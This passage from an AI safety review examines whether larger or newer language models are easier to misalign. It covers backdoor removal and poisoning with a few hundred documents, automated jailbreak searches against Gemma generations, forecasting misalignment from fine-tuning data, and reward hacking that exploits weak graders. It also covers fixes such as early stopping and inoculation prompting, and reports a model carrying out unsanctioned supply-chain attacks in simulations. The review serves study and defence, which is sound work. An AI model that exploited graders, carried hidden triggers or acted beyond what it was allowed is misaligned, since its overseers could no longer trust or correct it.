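Let $w$ be the share of the burden that comes from the faster-growing risk. The local exponent, which is the slope of the curve on logarithmic axes at a given size, is then a weighted average:

$$k_{\text{local}} = (1-w)k_1 + w k_2$$

As $N$ grows, so does $w$, and the average moves towards $k_2$. Differentiating gives the speed of the change:

$$\frac{d k_{\text{local}}}{d \ln N} = w(1-w)(k_2-k_1)^2$$

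This is never negative, so the curve can only get steeper. A power law fitted to small models averages the local exponents across those models' sizes, and the local exponent at every larger size is higher than that average.

In this invented example, $N$ is in billions and the burden is $100N^{0.5} + N^{1.5}$.

| Parameters | Slower risk | Faster risk | Total burden | Burden divided by $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
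| 1 billion | 100 | 1 | 101 | 101 |
| 10 billion | 316 | 32 | 348 | 35 |
| 100 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 1 trillion | 3,162 | 31,623 | 34,785 | 35 |

A power law fitted to the first three sizes has an exponent of 0.65, which suggests that safety work's share of the budget will keep falling. The fit predicts a burden of about 8,200 at one trillion parameters, but the true figure is more than four times that, and the share has started to rise.

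The result holds only if every risk follows a power law with a fixed exponent. If some risks level off or disappear in larger models, a fit to small models can be too pessimistic instead. Risks that developers have not detected add another error, because the data don't include their effects.

### The exponents Canale measured

Canale's first estimate uses public data from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). The data cover spam classifiers built from eight sizes of Pythia, the largest with 2.6 billion parameters. Pythia is an open family of models that all trained on the same amount of text. An automated attack searches for added text that makes a classifier give the wrong answer, and adversarial training then teaches the classifier to resist such attacks. Canale measured how much computing was needed to bring the attack's success rate down to 10% without losing more than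 two percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

The exponent was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. The compute used for the defence fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. However, the smallest model went through 60 rounds of training and the largest through 5, which may have inflated the compute used for small models and made the exponent too low. The exponent also applies to only one method. When the classifiers trained against a weaker attack, none reached the target.

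Canale's second study is a pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, except that the backdoor was tested only up to 14 billion. Each model received a small LoRA correction for one problem at a time. The tests for the first three problems were two-choice questions. The intervals are wider than usual because they allow for five analyses at once. Canale reached a verdict only if the whole interval fell on one side of a margin around 1.

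| Problem to correct | Exponent in compute | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Risky stated aims, such as seeking power | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | Not measurable | – | Undetermined |

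The favourable results are weaker for the largest models tested. In exploratory curved fits, the local exponent at 72 billion parameters is 1.15 for false answers and 0.99 for risky aims, both with wide intervals. A mixture of risks would produce this pattern. The result for false answers is also due in large part to the larger models giving fewer false answers before any correction. When Canale changed the target to halving each model's own error rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 (using a slightly different reading of the original target) to 0.57.

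The result for agreeing with the user shows the risk of relying on the largest model. The first training run at 72 billion parameters went badly. When it was the only run at that size, the exponent for models of 7 billion parameters and above was 1.22, which would mean a growing share of the budget. Two more runs at 72 billion went smoothly and lowered the exponent to 0.93.

Before correction, agreement with the user's view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, but the number of examples needed to correct this tendency did not clearly increase. A problem can therefore get worse as models get larger without becoming harder to fix, at least when the developer knows about it.

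The backdoor results show how much that knowledge matters. When the safety examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 of them removed the backdoor at every size. Without the trigger, 4,096 examples failed at four of the five sizes, so Canale could not fit an exponent to the number of examples needed. The design made removal harder than it might otherwise be, because the backdoor was in a separate set of added weights that the safety training could counteract but not change. The burden also leaves out the work of finding a problem, which may be most of the work for a hidden backdoor.

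### From defender's burden to attacker cost

The effort needed to defend a model is a separate quantity from the effort needed to attack it. The exponent of 0.48 for correcting risky aims doesn't measure how many bad examples would bring those aims back. Souly and colleagues' experiments, which the UK's AI Security Institute also describes, do measure the attacker's effort, at 250 poisoned documents, but they don't measure the effort of prevention or repair.

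To link the two, researchers would have to vary the defence on models of several sizes and measure the cheapest successful attack each time. Suppose the results followed

$$A = c\,\frac{B^s}{N^m}$$

where $A$ is the attacker cost, $B$ the effort spent on defence, and $c$, $s$ and $m$ are constants. The forecast corresponds to a positive $m$, meaning that larger models are cheaper to attack if the defence stays the same. To hold $A$ constant, the defender has to increase $B$ in proportion to $N^{m/s}$. With invented values of $m = 0.3$ and $s = 0.5$, a tenfold larger model would be half as expensive to attack, but four times the defence would restore the old cost. The forecast could then be true and still be affordable to offset, provided that the defence budget grew at least fourfold.

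*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* comes closest to such a measurement, for attacks through a model's input. On the spam task, the attacker had the advantage at every model size, because doubling the computing spent on adversarial training did not fully offset a doubling of the attacker's computing. The balance shifted in the defender's favour as models grew, and the study suggests that defence might eventually gain the advantage. These results come from small classifiers under one type of attack. Fine-tuning changes the weights that hold the defence, so the values of $m$ and $s$ for fine-tuning could be very different.

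### Extending a trend to lower poisoning rates

A forecast for pretraining must also extrapolate to much lower poisoning rates. The power law from Halder and colleagues relates the poisoning rate $\varepsilon$ to the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$. Their poison was random gibberish or French text after a trigger, and their five models had 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters. The fitted exponent $a$ was not a whole number, which is surprising because a simple argument predicts 2.

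A model with one parameter, $\theta$, might have a loss of $\theta^2/2$ on clean text and $(\theta-1)^2/2$ on poison. Training on clean text alone gives $\theta = 0$, and training on a mixture with a share $\varepsilon$ of poison gives $\theta = \varepsilon$. The poison raises the loss on clean text by $\varepsilon^2/2$, so doubling the share of poison quadruples that increase. Halder and colleagues prove that the same rule generally holds for any sufficiently smooth model that starts from its best setting for clean text.

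Their explanation for other exponents is that rare examples carry much of the information in the data. Imagine a training method that limits the influence of any one example to $\tau$. A low limit discards information from rare clean examples, and this error shrinks as $\tau^{-u}$ when the limit rises. A high limit gives the poison more influence, an error that grows as $\varepsilon\tau^{v}$. The two are equal when $\tau = \varepsilon^{-1/(u+v)}$. Because the loss depends on the square of the error, the harm is then proportional to

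$$\varepsilon^{2u/(u+v)}$$

With $u = 3$ and $v = 1$, for example, the exponent is 1.5. Halder and colleagues argue that training length acts as the limit in a language model, because a model trained for longer learns more from rare text and also absorbs more of the poison. Their proof covers a simplified model, and its application to language models is still a hypothesis.

Even in the simplified model, the exponent depends on how much data there is for each parameter. When data is scarce, a single poisoned example can ruin the parameter it affects, and the poisoning rate determines how many parameters are ruined. When data is plentiful, every parameter receives some poison, diluted by many clean examples. For one distribution of rare examples, the exponent is 0.5 with scarce data and 1 with plentiful data, so cutting the poisoning rate by a factor of 100 would reduce the harm tenfold in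 the first case and a hundredfold in the second. Halder and colleagues warn that their fitted law may not extend to arbitrarily low rates, so it only weakly supports the idea that realistic amounts of poison harm large models less than small ones.

On logarithmic axes, the exponent $a$ is the slope of the fitted line, and $C$ sets its intercept. Both $a$ and $C$ rose with model size. Halder and colleagues attribute the steeper slope to a better match between what larger models learn in training and what the clean test measures. In small models, a poor match adds harm that follows a different rule and lowers the exponent as training goes on. In larger models, this extra harm is small, and the exponent can rise above 1.

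Part of the rise in the intercept may be geometric. The intercept is the line's value at $\varepsilon = 1$, where all of the text is poison, which is far outside the range of the experiments. If the lines for a small and a large model cross at a low poisoning rate, the steeper line must be higher at $\varepsilon = 1$. Training length may also contribute, because the slope and intercept changed during training and the largest model's listed budget was 39.9 billion tokens, about twice what the study's formula gives for its size.

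A model can become misaligned while its perplexity on clean text, a measure of its general quality, hardly changes. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' largest model were 0.00016% of its training data. With an exponent of 1 and $C$ near 1, poison at that rate would raise perplexity on clean text by about two parts in a million, far too little for a developer to notice.

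## Checks against newer and stronger models

Newer models have come out since the first of these experiments, so researchers can start to check the forecast. They can compare successive releases, or use results from weaker models to predict how fine-tuning will affect stronger ones and count how many predictions are correct.

### Four generations of Gemma

In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Subhadip Mitra attacked one model from each of four generations of Gemma, released between 2024 and 2026. An automated search generated the attacks by disguising 400 harmful requests, for example through role-play or by encoding the text. In each of 200 rounds, the search tries 50 attacks, keeps the best of each type, and alters those to make the next batch. Mitra ran it three times per model with different random seeds, then measured how many of the saved attacks worked. Since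 a revision in November 2026, Mitra has counted an attack as successful only if another language model judges that the answer is harmful and not a refusal.

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 7 | 9 | 12 | 31 |
| Success after the search | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Success of the original requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Answers that were not refusals, after the search | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |

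Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable generation and Gemma 4 the least in every row. All three Gemma 3 runs also scored higher than every Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 run, though in one case only slightly (32.9% against 30.6%). But three runs per model are too few to establish statistical significance. Six results can be divided between two models, three each, in 20 ways, and two of those ways give one model the three highest results, so the p-value can't fall below 0.10. The first version of the study reported p-values of about 0.03, which Mitra has since traced to a programming error and withdrawn.

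The models grew with each generation, so Gemma 4 should have done worst if size were the main influence. Another change between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 must have outweighed any effect of size. With only one model per generation, we can't tell whether that change lowered the starting level or flattened the slope. The rise in Gemma 3 is also hard to explain. Mitra suspects that adding image input disturbed the earlier safety training, but Gemma 4 accepts images too. A different mix of training data or a change in the safety training method could also be responsible.

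The averages don't show that success rates for different kinds of attack changed sharply in opposite directions. Attacks asking for help with cybercrime succeeded 83% of the time against Gemma 3 and 2% against Gemma 4. Misinformation attacks succeeded 17% of the time against Gemma 2, 80% against Gemma 3 and 53% against Gemma 4. The misinformation results from the last three generations could therefore suggest that the forecast is roughly right, while the cybercrime results suggest the opposite. These category figures are less certain than the overall ordering, because when Mitra rechecked 46 "harmful" verdicts, a larger judge agreed with only 34.

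When Mitra replayed attacks developed against one model generation on another, only between 1.4% and 7.9% succeeded. Attacks developed against Gemma 3 worked 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4, while a new search for attacks on Gemma 4 reached 12.3%. A developer that tested Gemma 4 only with the Gemma 3 attacks would have underestimated its vulnerability about fivefold.

The results above all concern prompts. For fine-tuning, the closest comparison is EMERGE, in which the two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible. This is the opposite of the forecast, but Domingues and colleagues found no consistent link with release date among the remaining models. Both new models may also have scored low because they barely learned from the fine-tuning. Despite Gemma 4's low average, its deception score rose by 0.425, while none of the other seven behaviours moved by more than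 0.066.

### Successive frontier models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested several generations of frontier systems. In every system it examined, it found a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. But the expert time needed to find one has been increasing for certain models and types of request. Computer Weekly reports a rise from minutes to several hours. Expert time is one measure of attacker effort, and this increase is contrary to the forecast.

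However, AISI attacked a whole system, not just a model. A company that sells access to a model usually adds classifiers, separate programs that monitor the conversation and block dangerous material. Better classifiers could explain all the extra hours even if the model itself were as easy to misalign as before.

OpenAI has published a figure that separates improvements to the model from improvements to the system around it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company greatly improved the surrounding system for GPT-5.6, then did further work on the model itself for GPT-6 Astra. In its tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the improvement extends to longer interactions, which matters for attacks that depend on long prompts. The company also retests new models with jailbreaks from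 earlier testing periods. This is a sensible way to check for old faults, but if many of the attacks behind the 91.5% figure are also old, the figure may overstate the improvement against an attacker starting afresh, as in the Gemma experiment.

Results for Anthropic's recent models are more mixed. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an online review of the two models' system card (the developer's report on its tests), explains that they are the same model, with classifiers added to Fable. Tests of Mythos therefore come closer to measuring the model alone. In those tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 behaved better overall than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5, which is from another Anthropic product line. Mythos 5.1 cooperated somewhat more readily with misuse than Opus 5 did, and more often accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify.

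Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5, from its cheaper line of models, did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, including resistance to misuse. It was slightly worse at resisting prefilling, in which an attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, and at refusing to obey a harmful system message. Both measures bear directly on the forecast. Opus 5 handled harmful multi-turn conversations about as well as Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 did better on the company's website, where a system message contains safety instructions, than through the API without one. Test results for the same weights can therefore vary with what the company puts in the prompt.

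A model can also become harder to misuse but more inclined to misbehave unprompted. GPT-6 Astra refused far more jailbreaks than its predecessor, but in September 2026 AISI found that it carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other programs depend on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The forecast doesn't cover this behaviour if nobody induced it, but the finding is a reason not to treat jailbreak resistance as a measure of general alignment.

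These comparisons suggest that frontier models have not become steadily easier to misalign through prompts. They don't show how a fixed dose of bad training data would affect successive frontier models, and a developer could greatly improve a model's refusals without making them harder to remove through further training.

### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning results carry over from weaker models to stronger ones. Their benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, flattery and seeking power. It has more than 5,000 questions, each about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make one kind of misbehaviour more common.

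Ten of the datasets contain 1,000 examples of one flaw in one subject, such as flattery in business advice. Six contain only harmless questions and answers. The other 16 come from two real collections of training conversations, and most of these 16 have flawed examples mixed in at 10%, 25% or 50%.

To measure a failure mode, the researchers gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer out of four, and sampled its choice 20 times per question. They recorded an increase only if the change was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

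The researchers set aside nine datasets and the five most capable models for testing, so every test case paired a stronger model with unfamiliar data. The five models were Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Super and DeepSeek-V3.1. Capability was measured by score on a public index of test results, which is arguably a better guide to progress than parameter count. On this index, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 is among the stronger models and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 is among the weaker ones. The gap between the groups is small, though. The weaker models score 9 to 23 and the stronger ones about 24 to 37, and none of the five is close to the frontier of late 2026.

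The forecaster combines four signals, all available before anyone fine-tunes the target model:

- $F$, the failure mode's base rate, is how often it increased when the researchers fine-tuned the weaker models on other datasets.
- $C$, coherence, is how consistently the dataset pushes a model towards that failure mode. One language model samples the data and writes a short report, and another reads the report and gives a score.
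- $B$, breadth, is the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode. It allows for emergent misalignment, because a dataset that strongly teaches one kind of misbehaviour tends to produce others.
- $M$ is how often the target model already chooses the misaligned answers.

A logistic regression turns these into a probability. It adds the signals up, each with its own weight, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

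$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = -1.97 + 0.96F - 0.50C + 2.40B - 0.19M$$

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average. When all four are average, $x$ is −1.97 and the forecast is 12%. If the dataset is one standard deviation above average in both coherence and breadth, $x$ rises to −0.07 and the forecast to 48%. Raising only the model's own prior rate by one standard deviation lowers the forecast from 12% to 10%.

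The negative weight on coherence is an artefact. Coherence and breadth are almost perfectly correlated, so the regression can divide the weight between them in many ways. The negative weight therefore doesn't show that a dataset aimed directly at a failure mode is safer. Leaving coherence out did not make the forecasts worse.

Chen and colleagues compared forecasters mainly by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher number to a randomly chosen case where the failure mode increased than to a randomly chosen case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

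| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model, asked about itself | 0.45 |
| Frontier models, simply asked | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on the forecasting task | 0.68 |
| The failure mode's base rate alone | 0.71 |
| Three frontier models shown results from weaker models | 0.72–0.76 |
| A frontier model given the four signals | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression on the four signals | 0.80 |

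The regression was right 69.7% of the time on a version of the test in which half the cases were increases. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did no better than chance when simply asked for a prediction.

AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a forecaster can do well on it while giving probabilities that are far too high. The Brier score penalizes such errors, because it is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an increase as 1 and no increase as 0. Lower is better. The regression scored 0.134. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. A stricter baseline is to always answer 22%, the share of test cases that were increases, which would score about 0.173. The regression's score is a little under a quarter lower than that. The regression is useful for forecasting, but not nearly accurate enough to replace testing a model after fine-tuning.

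Results from weaker models helped predict those of stronger ones. Three frontier models acting as forecasters had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.64 without these results, and 0.72 to 0.76 with a table showing how weaker models had turned out after training on the same dataset. Results from one weaker model provided most of the benefit, and including more than about seven models brought no further gain. But predicting from the failure mode's base rate alone gives an AUROC of 0.71, without any results from the dataset in question. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning that some failure modes are more common than others.

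The regression also did as well on stronger models as it did when Chen and colleagues held out models and datasets at random (an AUROC of 0.80 in both cases). So there was no obvious break between weaker and stronger models within this range of capability, though one could still exist elsewhere. If insecure code has the threshold that Schreiber and Goldstein suggest, a forecaster trained only on small models would probably fail to predict it.

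Extending a trend from weaker models to stronger ones is risky, partly because the formula that fits the weaker models best may predict less well on the stronger ones. Chen and colleagues compared logistic regression with more flexible methods, including decision trees and a small neural network. On new datasets but familiar, weaker models, some of the flexible methods beat the regression, with AUROCs of up to 0.95 against 0.92. On the stronger models, their AUROCs fell to between 0.74 and 0.77, below the regression's 0.79.

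### The dataset matters more than the model

Chen and colleagues also divided the variation in outcomes among the 12 weaker models by source. The dataset accounted for 33% of it, the model for 19% and the failure mode for 8%. The remaining 40% depended on the combination of model and dataset, or was noise.

If each new model were more susceptible than the last to every kind of bad data, that trend would be part of the 19% attributed to the model, along with every other difference between models. If the trend held only for some kinds of data, as the size trend for insecure code may, it would be part of the 40%. Either way, a customer's choice of dataset would usually matter more than whether they fine-tune this year's model or last year's.

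The exact shares depend on what the researchers included, so they shouldn't be applied to other settings. The datasets ranged from verified astronomy questions to deliberate deception, and the choice of dataset would probably have accounted for a smaller share if all of them had been flawed. Subtracting each model's ordinary drift also removes some of the differences between models before the shares are calculated.

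*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma-3-12B, trained on tasks that were not necessarily harmful. The fine-tuned versions tended to be riskier than the originals, but in many categories the spread of shifts among versions of the same model was larger than the average shift. The average shift for a model, or for a generation of models, is therefore a weak guide to what a particular customer's fine-tuning will do.

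This also makes the forecaster's success weaker evidence about new models. Three of its four signals don't depend on the target model, so given the same dataset, it will make almost the same prediction for an old model and its successor. The one signal that could separate them, $M$, ranked the cases worse than chance when used alone. The forecaster could therefore score 0.80 whether newer models were more susceptible, less susceptible or no different. Chen and colleagues say that their system mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is.

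In the raw counts, failure modes increased in about 25% of the regression's training cases, which used the weaker models, and in 22% of the test cases, which used the stronger ones. The two sets involved different datasets, so this small gap isn't evidence of a decline, but the counts also show no sign of a steep rise.

The multiple-choice results also call for caution, because a model that picks the honest option from a list of four may still write something dishonest when it composes its own answer. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when they used the forecasts to remove suspect training examples. On the multiple-choice test, all four models were less misaligned with filtering than without it. But in open conversations of up to 30 turns with an AI auditor, GPT-4.1 trained on the filtered data was not clearly better than the version trained on the original data.

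The way they selected questions may also favour capable models. They discarded any question on which one of three frontier models chose the misaligned answer more than a fifth of the time. This removes ambiguous questions, but the right answers to the remaining ones could be obvious to a strong model, regardless of how it would behave in practice. Also, about 15% of the increases recorded after training on data that was not purely harmless were smaller than one percentage point.

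### Forecasts from small or partial training runs

A developer might also learn about a large model from a small version of it, or from the first part of its training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on this approach as part of a survey of work on the internal workings of models. According to the survey, developers can predict a model's average loss before training but often can't predict its individual abilities, because some appear suddenly. In an early study, Stella Biderman and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which passages a large model would memorise by looking at smaller models and at unfinished versions of the large one.

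*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes a way to predict when models will suddenly gain an ability. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and the more examples they get, the earlier it appears. By measuring this shift in models that didn't yet have the ability, the researchers could predict when larger models would gain it without fine-tuning. In some cases, the largest model they measured had used only a quarter of the compute needed. A similar method might work for susceptibility to misalignment, but a forecast about several model generations would have to cover much more than a fourfold increase in compute.

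In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated much further, to as many as a thousand times more queries. They estimated how likely each query in a small test was to produce a harmful answer, and found that the highest of these probabilities grew predictably as they added queries. A developer can use this to estimate whether a failure too rare to show up in testing will appear among millions of users. But each forecast covers one model under heavier use, and would have to be repeated for the next model.

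The most successful predictions across model sizes concern reward hacking, in which a model in reinforcement learning earns high scores by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. A developer can accidentally misalign its own model this way. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built a simulator that tracks how likely a model is to solve each training task, cheat on it or do something else. They fitted it to ten training runs of a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model on programming tasks. The simulator then predicted when cheating would make up at least half of all attempts by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

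The simulator's typical error was 11.3% on eight training recipes it had not seen, and its ranking of them had a correlation of 0.85 with the true order. Five real training runs of each recipe gave a worse estimate (23.5% error, 0.67 correlation) because repeated runs of one recipe differ so much. So at least one form of accidental misalignment follows similar dynamics in models nearly seven times apart in size. However, Deng and colleagues tested the simulator under favourable conditions. Both models came from one family and trained on tasks from the same pool, and the loopholes were known. The simulator also needed a sample of the larger model's behaviour before training.

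Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which flaw in its grader a model would exploit first. The model solved mathematics problems, and another language model graded its answers. Such graders sometimes accept meaningless answers, like a single bracket. For each of 14 kinds of bad answer, the researchers multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the grader accepted it. With 256 answers per training step, a kind that the model produces 2% of the time and the grader accepts 60% of the time yields about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. A kind that the model produces 0.5% of the time and the grader accepts 90% of the time yields about 1.2. The model should therefore exploit the first kind sooner, even though the grader is more likely to accept an answer of the second kind.

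In all 12 of the main runs in which the model learned to cheat, the trick with the highest product of grader weakness and model habit came first. The grader's weakness alone would have predicted the right trick in 6 of those runs, and the model's habits alone in 2. Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions in advance for 10 further runs, and 9 were correct. They had to plant the tricks through fine-tuning first, because the 1.5-billion-parameter model almost never used them otherwise, so natural behaviour might be harder to predict. But the method implies that a new model could be more prone to cheating than its predecessor because it tries more tricks, its grader is weaker, or both, and a developer can measure the two separately before training starts.

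Emergent misalignment also shows early signs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used a model's weights before fine-tuning to calculate how far the first training step would shift its answers to various prompts. This predicted which answers would shift over the full run, and the relationship had reached full strength by step 20. However, the calculation mostly identified prompts on which any fine-tuning easily changes the model's answers, which limits its use as a warning. The calculation for one dataset predicted the effects of another nearly as well, even though one of the two was a harmless control.

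Barez and colleagues warn that almost all the evidence for early-warning signs inside models is retrospective. Researchers usually find the sign after training, then look back through saved versions of the model to see when it first appeared. Lyu and colleagues made ten predictions in advance and nine were correct, which is stronger evidence than a much larger number of correct predictions made in retrospect. An equivalent test of the forecast about frontier models would be to publish a predicted susceptibility for an unreleased model, with the dataset, dose and fine-tuning method fixed beforehand, and then measure the model's actual susceptibility.

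## Measures that could slow or reverse the trend

A developer that expects its next model to be easier to misalign can change how fine-tuning works, what goes into pretraining, or which data it accepts. Most of these measures work better against accidents than against attacks, and researchers have tested few of them at more than one model size.

### Stopping early and learning slowly

A model fine-tuned on insecure code usually learns to write such code before it starts misbehaving elsewhere. Schreiber and Goldstein found this by saving copies of each model every few steps during runs of about 40 steps. For each copy, they measured task skill, the share of the final tendency to write insecure code that the model had already acquired. They then looked for the last copy that was not significantly more misaligned than a counterpart trained on secure code.

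Seven runs ended in emergent misalignment. In five of them, stopping at an earlier saved copy of the model avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task skill. In the other two, it kept 87% and 75%. Training had to stop at step 8 in both runs of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, but could continue to step 32 for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Size alone may not explain this difference, because training could continue to step 36 for the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which is equally large.

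OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not give Schreiber and Goldstein copies of GPT-4o from partway through training, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, the only reduced rate they tried. The gap in alignment scores between the insecure-code and secure-code models shrank 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of the task skill.

Early stopping did much worse on reckless medical advice. None of the 11 models with a safe copy could keep 90% of its training progress, and on average the last safe copy came after 39% of the total fall in training loss. The training data overlaps in subject with the test, so learning the task may partly amount to failing the test.

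A careful customer can use both methods, though both have limits. Stopping early keeps misalignment from spreading to other subjects, but the model still writes insecure code. A customer who doesn't know that a dataset is flawed also has no clean twin for comparison, and would have to compare each copy with the original model. A malicious customer has no reason to stop early, and can train for longer, raise the learning rate, or train directly on harmful answers instead of relying on emergent misalignment.

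Hostile prompts can also bring back some of the misalignment that early stopping seemed to prevent. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43% to 48% of the time when told to be malicious or evil, or when given a cue about insecure code, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the version trained on secure code. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed closer to its secure-code version. When told to be evil, it gave misaligned completions 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the secure-code version and 74% for the fully trained one. Results from the two largest open models tested therefore differ on whether early stopping prevents misalignment or only hides it.

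### Naming the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but not the answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began every training example with an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then removed the instruction after training. In a simple test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after training, often in capitals.

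They argue that the instruction works by making the Spanish unsurprising. Training changes a model more when it predicts the examples badly, so a model that already predicts Spanish has little left to learn about it. Similarly, telling the model during training that it is a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, though the models still learned the narrow tasks. Schreiber and Goldstein report that emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini fell from roughly 20% to 3%.

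The method can also weaken a backdoor that the developer has not found. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code containing a trigger with 6,000 examples of secure code without it. They largely disabled the trigger by adding the same instruction to every example, which described the model as malicious only when the prompt contained "an unusual token". A developer could therefore use the method without knowing the trigger or which examples were poisoned, but would still need to suspect a backdoor, because instructions that mentioned no trigger worked much less well.

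A separate paper by Wichers and colleagues, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions that bring out the unwanted trait more strongly before training suppress it better afterwards. A developer can therefore compare candidate instructions on the untrained model, without a training run for each.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting on frontier models. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) lists high-risk training of Claude Opus 4.6 among the method's uses. A 2025 paper by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reports that the method cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning. This is the best evidence that it works on large models in realistic training, but it does not show how the effect changes with model size.

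### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

After some of these fixes, the model still misbehaves when a particular cue is present. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three common fixes in *Conditional misalignment* and found this problem with all three.

Diluting bad data with good data gave the clearest result. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the eight original questions about emergent misalignment. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. The rate rose to 25.0% when they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data. With the same instruction but only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

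Further training on good data worked better. A GPT-4o model was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the coding instruction, it gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions, about ten times the rate without the instruction but still low.

Inoculation prompting can create unexpected cues that trigger the behaviour it is meant to suppress. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that makes a model adopt Hitler's persona when a question asks for a particular format. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers to such questions. The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the inoculated models almost never claimed to be Hitler when that instruction was absent, but nearly always did when it was present. Telling a model never to adopt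 an unexpected character could also trigger the persona. Results varied widely between training runs, and when the researchers used a different inoculation prompt, only close copies of that prompt worked as cues.

This does not invalidate Anthropic's result. Dubiński and colleagues point out that production reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers and includes its reasoning, both of which seem to make inoculation more effective. When they inoculated GPT-4.1 using its own false answers to trivia questions, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned under the exact training prompt, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the false answers. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the misalignment rate was 3.1% when the training data included the written reasoning and 6.3% when it did not. None of these experiments compared model sizes within a family.

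These fixes matter to the forecast mainly because they can distort measurements of susceptibility. A developer could apply one to a new model, get better results on the standard tests than last year, and conclude that susceptibility has fallen when the model now misbehaves only in response to a cue that the tests lack.

### Making the cue unreachable

One way to keep users from triggering the unwanted trait with the inoculation prompt is to use a prompt they cannot type. Africa and Holmes add a new token to the model's vocabulary and train only that token to represent the trait. They use it as the inoculation prompt and delete it before release. In a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice, an ordinary English inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after a standard version of inoculation prompting and 0.1% of the time after their version.

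The method hides the behaviour rather than erasing it. Africa and Holmes gave a simulated attacker the model's weights and used an automated search to write the prompt. The search restored the trait almost as fully as under ordinary inoculation in Gemma and about half as fully in OLMo, but failed on Qwen. The method did not work against flattery or harassment. All three models had between 27 and 32 billion parameters, so the study does not show how the results vary with model size.

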